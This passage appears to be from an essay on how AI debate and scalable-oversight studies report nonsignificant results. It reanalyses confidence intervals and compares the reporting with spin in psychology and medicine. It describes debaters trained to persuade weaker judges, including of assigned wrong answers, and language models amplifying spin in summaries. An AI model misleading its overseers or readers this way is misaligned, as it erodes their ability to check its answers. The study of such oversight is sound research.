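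According to the abstract, people corrected the AI's errors less often "even when overall human accuracy rose". Shi and colleagues also warn that the comparisons between conditions are observational, so differences between the people in each condition may explain some of the effect.

The result for subtask delegation applies mainly to the interface used in the study. On one of the eight datasets, which tests cultural knowledge, the model filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions left no subtask for the person to answer. People working on that dataset were mostly reviewing the model's answers, so their results provide little evidence about dividing a question among people who must answer the parts themselves.

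## Null results reported in blog posts and model-judge studies

In late 2023, researchers at Anthropic posted an informal update on training Claude 2, a language model, to debate. Later authors have variously described the results as promising, as failing to show significant gains, and as showing no improvement. Each description has some basis, because the experiment examined both whether training the judge helps and whether better debaters help.

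### Training a judge and its debaters

The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge, also an AI model, could not see the stories. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and software checked the quotations in each argument against the story. Training rewarded debaters for making the judge favor their assigned answer. At the same time, the researchers trained the judge to predict the correct answers. They used 1,586 questions for training and another 500 for testing. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge that saw only the questions and answer choices.

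| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The update reports these accuracies without confidence intervals. If each step had 500 independent judgments, the 95% interval for the 4.6-point rise would be about −1 to +10 points (p = 0.09). The test questions were the same at every step, and if that produced a correlation of 0.5 between steps, the interval would be about 1 to 8 points (p = 0.02). Each accuracy also averages over several debaters, which should narrow the interval further. The judge probably improved, but a single training run cannot show how much the gain would vary across runs.

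The averages for each judge cover all the debaters, so the rise mostly reflects the judge's training. To find out whether better debaters help, the researchers plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, a chess scoring system based here on how often each debater wins. They saw no strong effect, and thought this was more likely due to the limited abilities of current models than to a flaw in debate.

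A later forum post on mathematics debates described this as "no improvement" with rising Elo, which misreports the lack of a strong effect as no effect at all. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* states that earlier training work "failed to show significant increases" in accuracy. Most readers will assume that a test found no significant increase, but the update reported an increase and did not report a test. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mention "promising results", which is consistent with the accuracy table but doesn't take the chart into account.

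### The training gain of 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a paper from NYU, kept the judge fixed, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debaters. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on earlier judgments. Judge accuracy was 4 points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training (p < 0.000001).

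That p-value is surprisingly small for a test on 433 questions. A gain of 4 points is about 17 more correct answers. Even if 17 answers had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, an exact test would give p ≈ 0.00002. The published test must have used more information than one right-or-wrong judgment per question, probably from repeated debates. If it treated repeated debates on a question as independent, it overstated the evidence that the gain extends to new questions. The gain is probably real, and the conclusion's description of it as "small but significant" is a good one.

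The researchers contrast this gain with consultancy, where training made the consultants more persuasive but the judge no more accurate. One heading reads "Better debaters (but not consultants) yield more accurate judgments". The researchers test each trend against zero and not against the other, so they are comparing significance labels. In a caption, they call the consultancy trend "indistinguishable from noise", which fairly describes that trend alone.

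In an additional experiment with one speech per side, the trend for consultancy was positive but nonsignificant (p > 0.15 for every type of consultancy). The experiment also allowed a more direct comparison, because when the judge reads one speech from each of two consultants, the format is identical to a one-speech debate and only the models' training differs. In the second half of training, the judge was significantly more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with every version of the consultant except the last. This comparison is better evidence for debate training than the contrast between trends, but the exception matters because the last version of the consultant had the most training.

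### Negative results in a comment thread

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is one of the most positive papers on debate. When judges couldn't read the stories, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debate and 54% after consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. In reply to the forum reader who had objected to the abstract, one of the authors agreed to add caveats.

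The author also reported that in the team's first experiments, where judges and debaters had the same information, debate failed to raise the judge above its unaided accuracy. Models weaker than GPT-4 seemed unable to judge debates, and when GPT-4 already did well alone, reading a debate mostly added noise. The author did not consider these results strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on them before moving to QuALITY.

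This is a sensible way to describe a null result, but few people who cite the paper will see it. An appendix discusses the early attempts, but the explanation of how little they should count is in the comment. The comment gives no sample sizes or accuracies, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval or combine the results with later ones. They also cannot tell whether debate had no effect on those tasks or the tests were too small and the models too weak to reveal one.

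Readers also lose information about how the researchers chose the successful task. The team settled on QuALITY after debate had failed elsewhere. This makes the QuALITY result a poor guide to how often debate works, though no less reliable in itself. If several teams try many tasks and write at length only about the ones where debate helps, the average published benefit will be too high even if every paper is accurate.

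Papers can also leave out favorable results. The author mentioned that the team had given GPT-4 the transcripts of the 2023 human debates to judge, and that it was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The paper left out that result too.

Unlike most reports of null results, the comment states what would count against debate. The author wanted to see GPT-5 debate before a GPT-4 judge with no hidden information, and would become less optimistic if this failed to raise the judge's accuracy on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.

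### Stronger debaters and other tasks

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compared 20 debaters, made from four models with different ways of selecting or revising arguments. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on a wider range of tasks. On tasks with a hidden text, stronger debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy. On "closed" tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, accuracy varied little. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect "relatively small", and the trend is based on only five debaters.

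Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. On closed tasks, debate was significantly better when GPT-3.5 was the judge (p = 0.037) but not when Gemini Pro 1.0 was (p = 0.1). They interpret the two results together as a sign of "either small or no benefit", rather than concluding that debate helps one model and not the other. The forum post on mathematics debates left out this caution and reported that debate had beaten the unaided judge for "only one of the four judges".

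The closed tasks had 640 questions in all, so with accuracy near 70%, the interval for each judge would extend about 5 points either way, or less if the shared questions add precision. That fits "small or no benefit" fairly well. The difference was also nonsignificant on questions with images (p = 0.11), but there was only one such task. With its 128 questions, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, so the result is much weaker evidence of a small or no benefit.

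Kenton and colleagues are less careful with another group's null result. In their review of earlier work, they say debate was "ineffective" when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the 2023 NYU study, but the interval for that comparison included a benefit of 10 points.

### Three small experiments online

Researchers use blog posts to report experiments too small or unfinished for a paper. In 2024, the NYU group posted two pilots in which people who could not program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. Each pilot had five judges, four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. GPT-4 Turbo argued in one pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the other.

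The group dropped the project because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers and, on harder questions, made too many mistakes on both sides. According to the write-up, this was not a negative result for debate, because judges did so well with a single consultant that the experiment failed to reproduce the problem it was meant to study, in which a persuasive expert misleads a layperson.

The numbers support that explanation. With ten sessions of each kind, a pilot cannot show a significant benefit from debate if judges get six or more right with a consultant, even if they get all ten right after debate (Fisher's exact test, treating the sessions as independent). Still, if researchers stop whenever consultancy goes well and keep only the settings where it does badly, debate will look better in the published studies than it would across all the settings they tried.

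The mathematics experiments used 100 grade-school problems, each with a wrong answer and a false proof that the team had generated. Seven models debated and four judged. The team reported that debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge and only slightly beat consultancy. The word "consistently" is well chosen because it allows for a benefit in some cases. With 100 problems, though, the interval for one judge and one debater would extend about 12 points either way, as in the invented Study A.

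The team also concluded that the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges "doesn't transfer" to mathematics. With seven debaters, a correlation between skill and accuracy must reach about 0.75 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. An automated summary under the post also misdescribed the work as being about "improving AI reasoning on math problems", when the experiment tested whether a weaker judge could supervise debaters, not whether debate makes models better at mathematics.

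Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* had the smallest budget, about $60, and one of the clearest positive results. It reran the QuALITY experiment with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and 40 questions per condition. The judge got 33 questions right after debate and 16 without help. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the difference is 42.5 percentage points, with an interval from 23 to 62. Fleming had predicted a gain of at least 20 points, which the result supports despite the small sample.

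The table lists 46 correct answers across the two consultancy conditions, but those conditions had 13 and 39, for a total of 52 out of 80. Average consultancy accuracy was therefore 65%, not 57.5%, which reduces debate's advantage from 25 percentage points to 17.5. The interval for the corrected advantage runs from about 3 to 32 points, so debate was still more accurate.

Fleming overinterprets a smaller difference. The judge got 30 answers right when it could ask the debaters questions and 33 when it could not. Fleming takes this as a sign that such questions help only when the debaters are better optimized. But the interval for the difference runs from −10 to +25 points (p ≈ 0.4), so there is no reason to look for an explanation.

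The original paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, was too confident about the same comparison. It states in a heading that interaction (letting judges ask questions) "does not improve accuracy", because human judges did equally well with and without it. If each condition had about 200 of the 953 test judgments, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 6 points either way. Judges erred 12% of the time, so interaction could have prevented up to half of their errors without the experiment detecting it.

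### Three model pairings out of five

The most informative null results in this group come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, released in May 2026. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed as a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. No model was assigned an answer to argue for, which made this baseline tougher than the consultancy in most earlier studies.

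The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, because consultancy made judges more inclined to accept any answer, which plain accuracy can hide. For one class of answers, say the incorrect ones, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right, with recall $R$, the share of incorrect answers that the judge catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this score for correct and incorrect answers. The table gives it in points out of 100.

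| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 |

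*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' forum post about the study, calls the last two results "basically null". Here the data justify the phrase, because each comparison used nearly 1,000 problems and the intervals exclude any gain above 4 points. An appendix specifies that these are not "strict nulls" and that the data rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. The main text less carefully states that debate "has no effect" on these pairings.

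The researchers also found a real difference between the two groups of pairings in this experiment, not just a difference in significance labels. The intervals in the first three rows all start at 6.1 or higher, while those in the last two all end at 3.7 or lower.

### How much depended on the prompt

The size of the gain is much less certain than its interval suggests. For the larger Qwen pairing, the researchers repeated the judging with a simpler prompt, a stronger judge, and both together.

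| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+10.5 to +17.8) | +7.3 (+4.5 to +10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 (+0.8 to +5.8) | +1.9 (−0.5 to +4.4) |

The interval around the original estimate excludes the other three estimates. This kind of interval accounts for the choice of problems but not the choice of prompt or judge. The gain shrank because scores after consultancy rose from 69 to 82, while scores after debate barely changed across the four versions. The original prompt had urged the judge to be skeptical, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject too many correct answers when it had no critique to read.

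The researchers treat 7.3 as the better estimate for this pairing, but the forum post gives 14 in its takeaways and mentions the smaller gain only in a list of concerns near the end. The researchers did not rerun the logic pairings with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

The paper's title, "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models", is broader than these results. It omits the two pairings where debate did not help and the restriction to code and logic. "Reward" also suggests training, but the researchers measured only how well judges labeled answers and did not train a model on the labels. The abstract states most of these limits, and the forum post's title, a question about when debate helps, describes the study better.

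After publishing the post, the researchers received feedback that it undersold the paper, so they added a bolder summary stating that debate helped when the judge was "above a capabilities threshold". Nobody had set a threshold beforehand, and the paper reports that the judge's raw ability does not predict which pairings benefit.

### Was the explanation for the nulls tested?

According to the paper, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and neither held in the two that did not, so the experiment cannot show whether each condition matters separately.

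Five pairings are also too few to confirm an explanation found by comparing them. A characteristic unrelated to whether debate succeeds would still have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The researchers considered at least four characteristics: the judge's raw ability, how much better the debater is at checking answers than at producing them, the critic's advantage over the judge, and how often the judge checks claims. If all four were irrelevant and unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one would separate the groups perfectly would be about 34%. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis and acknowledge that five pairings cannot establish a law.

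Rerunning the Qwen experiments with a stronger judge partly tests the claim about the critic's advantage. The gain should shrink when the judge is as capable as the critic, and it fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. There was no comparable test of the judge's checking. To run one, researchers could take a pairing where debate failed, have the judge verify the critic's claims, and see whether a gain appears.

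The evidence on checking comes from reviewed samples of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. For gpt-oss, the share of judgments with real checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, a drop far too large to be chance. For the smaller Qwen pairing, it fell from 67% to 53%. With about 70 transcripts per condition, the interval for that 14-point drop runs from roughly a 2-point rise to a 30-point drop. The drop was much larger, from 61% to 25%, when the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening.

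The study's other null result, that rebuttals add nothing to the critic's opening, has better support. In the three pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems, so rebuttals could have changed accuracy by at most 6 points on these problems. Reporting this agreement rate makes a null result easy to interpret, and researchers can do so whenever the same judge sees the same problems in both conditions.

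### Many judgments, few models

The five comparisons of debate with consultancy use about 6,000 judgments in total, which show precisely how these judges performed on these problems with these prompts. But someone who wants to use debate with a different pair of models has a sample of only five comparisons to generalize from.

The clustering problem arises here too, with model pairings in place of people. If the five pairings were a random sample of those somebody might use, the average gain would be 9.0 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +18.5. The interval is wide because the gains vary so much between pairings. For a single new pairing, the range would be about −14 to +32. The pairings were not a random sample, and five results are too few to check the assumptions behind these ranges, but adding more programming problems would not narrow them much. Ten pairings that varied as much as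 these would narrow the interval for the average from about 10 points either way to less than 6.

Tasks and debaters limit other studies in the same way. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models, but these covered only 1,152 questions from nine tasks. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy after debate rose for some AI judges and fell for others, so even a precise result from one judge would have been a poor predictor of the others' results.

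## How common these errors are in other sciences, and what prevents them

Researchers in psychology, animal behavior and medicine also misreport nonsignificant results, and several teams have measured how often. One of the highest estimates comes from Murphy and colleagues, who examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021, whose discussion sections mentioned a nonsignificant result. They estimate that 81% of such articles (95% interval 76% to 85%) may have interpreted the result as showing no effect. About 58% did so for people in general, not just for the participants. Only about 5% discussed the possibility that the study missed a real effect.

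Animal research looks much better in how abstracts interpret nonsignificant results, but just as bad in how they report them. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, collected 63 statements from abstracts that drew a wider conclusion from a nonsignificant result. Only 18 (29%) claimed outright that there was no effect, and the rest hedged with words such as "suggest". But when abstracts simply reported a result, 174 of 278 statements (63%) said there was no effect, and so did 37 of 44 titles.

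### What counts as an error

Much of the gap between 29% and 81% comes from the coding rules. The two teams classified some of the same wordings differently.

| Wording | Murphy and colleagues | Farrar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not find an effect" | Correct | "No effect" |
| The groups "were similar" | Error | Separate category |
| The findings "suggest" no difference | Error in a published example | Hedged |
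| The groups "do not differ" | Error | "No effect" |

Murphy and colleagues usually coded one statement per article. If an article had several, they chose the one that best revealed what its authors believed, and this was very often the mistaken one. Their 81% is therefore closer to the share of articles with at least one mistaken statement than to the share of all statements that were mistaken. Two coders agreed on whether a statement was an error only 79% of the time, and the lead authors settled the disagreements. The published interval accounts for sampling variation but not for these judgment calls. Earlier studies of psychology journals, some with more lenient rules, found rates from 38% to 72%.

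None of these rates can be applied to oversight research. Both teams selected articles that discussed a nonsignificant result, from fields with different customs, and neither measured how often researchers treat a favorable trend as a finding. The best-known oversight papers are not a random sample, so estimating a rate would require selecting papers by a fixed rule, publishing the coding rules and having two people apply them. Even then, if 40 of 50 papers made the error, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 percentage points on either side of 80%.

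Farrar and colleagues compared how animal research articles worded the same result in the results section and the abstract. Of 119 results that the results sections correctly called nonsignificant, the abstracts reported 67 (56%) as "no effect". Farrar and colleagues suggest that word limits and the incentive to make bold claims cause this change. The titles of the 2022 debate papers are likewise more definite than the wording of their results.

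### Medical trials

Medical journals ask authors to report confidence intervals, but an interval does not help if they ignore it in their conclusions. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, read the abstracts of 50 trials with nonsignificant main results in four leading journals. Of these, 48 gave a confidence interval. Yet 28 concluded that the treatments did not differ, 19 stressed only that the result was not significant, and just one acknowledged uncertainty.

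One of their examples is a trial of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries in 230 patients with chest pain. Patients who had the procedure could exercise 16.6 seconds longer than those given a placebo procedure, with an interval from −8.9 to 42.0 seconds. The trialists had designed the study to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies inside that interval. They nevertheless concluded in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo would.

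Medical researchers have also counted the opposite error, usually as part of a broader category called spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) defines spin as reporting that highlights a treatment's benefit despite a nonsignificant main result, or that distracts readers from that result. The paper found spin in the conclusions of 58% of 72 abstracts (95% interval 46% to 70%) and in 18% of titles. These figures cover more than reading a trend as support, because spin also includes ignoring the main outcome and emphasizing a significant secondary one.

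Both kinds of error can appear in the same literature. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer. In 20 of the 25, the authors used optimistic language such as "trend toward improvement", and in the other five they claimed without support that treatments were equivalent.

*Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends* (Otte, Vinkers and colleagues, 2022) searched trial reports for 505 phrases such as "marginally significant" and "a nonsignificant trend". At least one appeared in 8.65% of reports, and that share stayed stable over the three decades. Of the p-values found next to these phrases, 68% were between 0.05 and 0.15, and the median was 0.06.

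The share of trials that misreport their results may be higher or lower than 8.65%. Some of the phrases described significant results, and an author may honestly call a difference "a nonsignificant trend". But the search would miss an author who wrote that a treatment "showed promise". The 8.65% also cannot be compared with the 58% above, because the total includes trials that had no nonsignificant results to describe.

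### What the wording does to readers

Few researchers have tested whether such wording changes what readers believe. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, found that only two of 35 reports had examined its effect on readers. One was *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), a randomized trial in which 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant main result. Half read an original abstract with spin and half a rewritten version. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). The wording probably raised their ratings, but the effect could have been tiny.

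The effect was larger among patients and caregivers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, which had 900 participants. Boutron and colleagues report that news stories with spin raised the rated benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of study the story described. Both the texts and the readers differed, so this does not show that patients are easier to mislead than clinicians.

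The rewritten abstracts were not always neutral. In one pair, the hazard ratio for breast cancer progression was 0.92 (interval 0.74 to 1.14), so the data were compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, while the version without spin concluded that it "was not more effective", which treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. At least some of the measured gap is therefore between a version that was too favorable and one that was too unfavorable. A third version that stated the uncertainty would have been a better comparison.

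### Language models as readers

People increasingly read research through summaries by language models, and tests suggest that models can repeat or even strengthen misleading wording. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 trial. On average, spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. The spin also carried over into plain-language summaries the models wrote. Only models rated these summaries, and the three that did so scored those based on spun abstracts 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit.

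When asked to identify spin, the models had an average accuracy of 67% and a best score of 97%. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment cut the average gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. The models read the same rewritten abstracts as the clinicians, so these figures also partly measure how readers respond to the phrase "was not more effective".

A summary can also make a finding sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model summaries with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped quantities, changed the past tense to the present or turned a finding into a recommendation. The odds of such broad claims were nearly five times as high in model summaries of medical articles as in summaries by experts. Overall, the odds were about 1.9 times as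 high when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it simply asked for a summary. The models varied widely, and Claude models broadened claims least. The study did not single out nonsignificant results, but changing "did not help" to "does not help" would be the same kind of change.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested how AI models interpret p-values. In one question, patients in one group lived an average of 8.2 months and those in another lived 7.5, and the models had to say which average was higher among the patients in the study. The answer doesn't depend on the p-value, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude tended to change their answers when the p-value crossed 0.05 or 0.10. Academic researchers had made the same mistake in earlier studies. Adding the American Statistical Association's principles to the prompt did not help and may have made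 the problem worse.

The models in these three studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may behave differently. Models may also help catch misleading wording. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked models whether 250 cancer trials had met their main goal, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from more of the abstract. The best model wrongly called ten trials successful from the conclusions but corrected itself after reading the full abstract. In six of those ten, the conclusions did not mention the main outcome. In two others, the model had confused the new treatment with the control, so a person still has to check each trial the model flags. Researchers could run the same check on an oversight paper, but they should ask the model what range of effects the data allow,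 not whether the result was positive.

### From an interval to an equivalence test

The first remedy is to report the estimate with its confidence interval and describe both ends of the interval in words. The second is to decide how large an effect must be to matter. Murphy and colleagues note that no article in their sample specified this.

For debate, the choice depends mainly on cost and on how much harm a wrong judgment does. Suppose a team decides, before collecting data, that a change in accuracy of less than 5 percentage points would not justify replacing one adviser with two debaters. It can then run an equivalence test as follows:

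1. Test the hypothesis that debate raises accuracy by 5 points or more.
2. Test the hypothesis that debate lowers accuracy by 5 points or more.
3. If both one-sided tests reject at the 0.05 level, conclude that the true difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 gives the same result. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error on one side only.

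The two invented studies described earlier both had p = 0.33. Study A, with 100 judgments per group, fails the test because its 90% interval runs from −4 to +16 points. Study B, with 10,000 per group, passes because its interval runs from −0.4 to +1.6. Among real studies, the 2023 comparison of AI debate with AI consultancy would fail, with an interval from about −13 to +8. The result on research guidelines in *Confirmation bias* would pass, with an interval from about −3.0 to +0.3. These last two calculations apply the 5-point margin after the fact, so they only illustrate the method.

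Failing an equivalence test does not show that an effect exists. Study A shows neither a difference nor equivalence, so its result is inconclusive. A very large study may show both, for example if debate raises accuracy by 1.5 points and the interval excludes both zero and 5.

### How many judgments it takes

Ruling out an effect takes a larger study than most in this field. Let $a$ be the accuracy in both groups and $\Delta$ the margin. If the true difference is zero, the number of independent judgments needed in each group for 80% power is

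$$n = \frac{2a(1-a)\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from testing each side at the 5% level. The 1.282 gives each test a 90% chance of success, so that both succeed 80% of the time. With accuracy of 75% and a margin of 5 points, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \times 8.56}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}285$$

That is about 16 times as many judgments per group as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had in its AI conditions. The table gives the numbers for other margins. The last column assumes that each judge makes ten judgments, all in one condition, and that those ten judgments have a correlation of 0.1 with each other.

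| Margin | Independent judgments per group | Judgments per group with repeated judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 322 | about 610 |
| 5 points | 1,285 | about 2,440 |
| 3 points | 3,569 | about 6,780 |

Assuming that the true difference is exactly zero is optimistic. With 1,285 judgments per group, power drops to about 73% if debate helps by 1 point and to 54% if it helps by 2.

Some design choices reduce the number of judgments needed. A team that only wants to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and does not care whether debate does harm, needs only the first of the two tests and about 930 judgments per group. Using the same questions in both conditions also reduces the number, to about 640 per condition if the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5.

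### Differences between effects, and repeated judges

Comparing debate's benefit between two kinds of debater, such as humans and AIs, takes even more data, because the difference between two benefits combines the uncertainty of four accuracies instead of two. Each group must therefore be twice as large. To show that the two benefits are within 5 points of each other, researchers would need about 2,570 judgments in each of the four groups, or more than 10,000 in total. Most teams cannot collect that many and should report the difference with its confidence interval instead.

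The analysis should also account for repeated judges and questions. For judge $i$ and question $j$, with $D = 1$ for debate and $D = 0$ for consultancy, a suitable model is

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + (\beta_1 + w_i + x_j)\,D$$

Here $u_i$ is the judge's general skill and $v_j$ is how easy the question is. The terms $w_i$ and $x_j$ let the effect of debate vary across judges and questions, and $\beta_1$ is the effect for a typical judge and question. Leaving out $w_i$ and $x_j$ can make the standard error too small, as happened in one of the models in *Confirmation bias*. With very few judges, the model cannot estimate these terms well, so it is safer to calculate one difference per judge and analyze those differences.

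Benchmark researchers have begun to use mixed models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a reported drop in language models' accuracy on altered versions of school mathematics problems. With a mixed model, the drop was significant for 8 of 20 language models. For five of those eight, it was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. Counting significant results still only compares the labels "significant" and "nonsignificant", but the paper also plots each estimate with its interval, so readers can see how large the drops were.

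### Bayes factors

Bayes factors can favor "no effect" as well as limit how much a p-value of 0.04 counts for, so Farrar and colleagues recommend them as an alternative to equivalence testing. To calculate one, a researcher must first say what sizes of effect to expect if there is an effect. This expectation, called the prior, can heavily influence the result.

A simple prior assumes that true effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation $\tau$. A large $\tau$ means that the researcher expects large effects. If $z$ is the estimate divided by its standard error $SE$, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is

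$$BF = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{SE^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\right)$$

A value of 5 means the data are five times as probable if debate has no effect as under the alternative. The table applies the formula to the two invented studies.

| Expected size of effects ($\tau$) | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 points | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 points | 2.2 | 20 |

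The studies have the same p-value but different Bayes factors. Study A provides almost no evidence either way unless the researcher expected very large effects. Study B favors no effect under every prior in the table, but the strength of the evidence ranges from 2 to 1 up to 20 to 1. On a common scale that Otte and colleagues describe, a Bayes factor of 2.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 5.1 is "substantial" and 20 is "strong".

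An effect of 20 points is nearly impossible when judges already reach 75% accuracy, because a perfect judge would gain only 25. A prior that gives such large effects substantial weight favors "no effect" mainly because the alternative is implausible. Researchers should therefore choose the prior before seeing the data, justify it from earlier results and show the answer under at least one other reasonable prior. This Bayes factor tests an effect of exactly zero, so the interval is more informative about whether the effect is too small to matter.

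### Wording that fits the result

Good wording depends on whether the study was inconclusive or ruled out a worthwhile effect. These examples use the numbers from Studies A and B and assume that Study B's team set a 2-point margin in advance.

| Place | Study A, inconclusive | Study B, worthwhile effect ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Debate or a Single Adviser? An Inconclusive Test of Judge Accuracy" | "Debate Changed Judge Accuracy by Less Than 2 Points on Hard Reading Questions" |
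| Abstract | "Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 72% with consultancy (difference 6 points, 95% interval −6 to 18). The data are compatible with a large benefit or a modest harm." | "Judges were right 75.3% of the time with debate and 74.7% with consultancy (difference 0.6 points, 90% interval −0.4 to 1.6, within our planned margin of 2)." |
| News summary | "Judges did somewhat better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but the study was too small to show whether debate was the reason." | "On this reading test, judges did about equally well whether they heard a debate or a single adviser." |

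The examples use the past tense for what happened in the study, and all except the Study B title include what debate was compared with. A suitable sentence for a difference between groups would be: "The benefit of debate was 8 points larger with human debaters than with AI debaters, but the interval for that difference runs from −9 to 25."

Published examples of good wording can have flaws. Hemming and colleagues praise the wording of a stroke trial in which the odds of a poor outcome were 1.25 times as high with treatment (95% interval 0.97 to 1.60). The abstract states that the treatment "worsened outcomes" and adds that this could be due to chance. The caveat is useful, but "outcomes were worse with treatment" would have reported the same difference without attributing it to the treatment.

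### Objections

The threshold for significance is arbitrary, and some critics say the same of any threshold. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* reports that 28.5% of 22,500 trials were significant at 0.05 but only 14.2% at 0.005, so half of the significant results would lose that label under the stricter rule. A 5-point margin is also a choice, but it reflects how much accuracy is worth, which people can debate using costs and consequences. A reader who prefers 3 points can check the published interval against that margin instead. Hemming and colleagues argue in favor of a fixed significance threshold that strict control of it limits false positives.

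Cost is a harder problem. Michael and colleagues' human debates took about two person-hours each. If consultancies took as long, 1,285 sessions in each condition would need more than 5,000 person-hours. Few groups can pay for that, and AI judges, though cheaper, cannot fully replace people in studies of how people judge. But a small study can be useful without ruling anything out if it reports the counts and the interval, because others can then combine it with later studies. Describing the result honestly adds no cost, but not all small studies do so. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, on hip and knee replacement, found that 40 of 147 reports presented nonsignificant or unfeasible results as feasible or effective.

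The last objection is that readers ignore cautious titles and abstracts, and there is some evidence for it. In the 2014 trial, clinicians were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article when the abstract had spin (95% interval 0.08 to 1.47), even though they rated the research as less rigorous. But in Murphy and colleagues' study, articles that misread a nonsignificant result had about 18 fewer citations than the others, with an interval from 46 fewer to 8 more. That comparison adjusted only for year of publication, so it cannot show the effect of the wording, but it gives little support to the idea that the error makes a paper much more influential.

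A title can also be cautious without being vague. "Debate Changed Judge Accuracy by Less Than 2 Points" is as definite as "Debate Does Not Help" and more informative. Only authors with inconclusive results have to give up a bold title, because they have no bold finding to report. Journals could make this easier by asking authors to confirm, on submission, that readers will not mistake a nonsignificant result for the absence of an effect, as Murphy and colleagues suggest.
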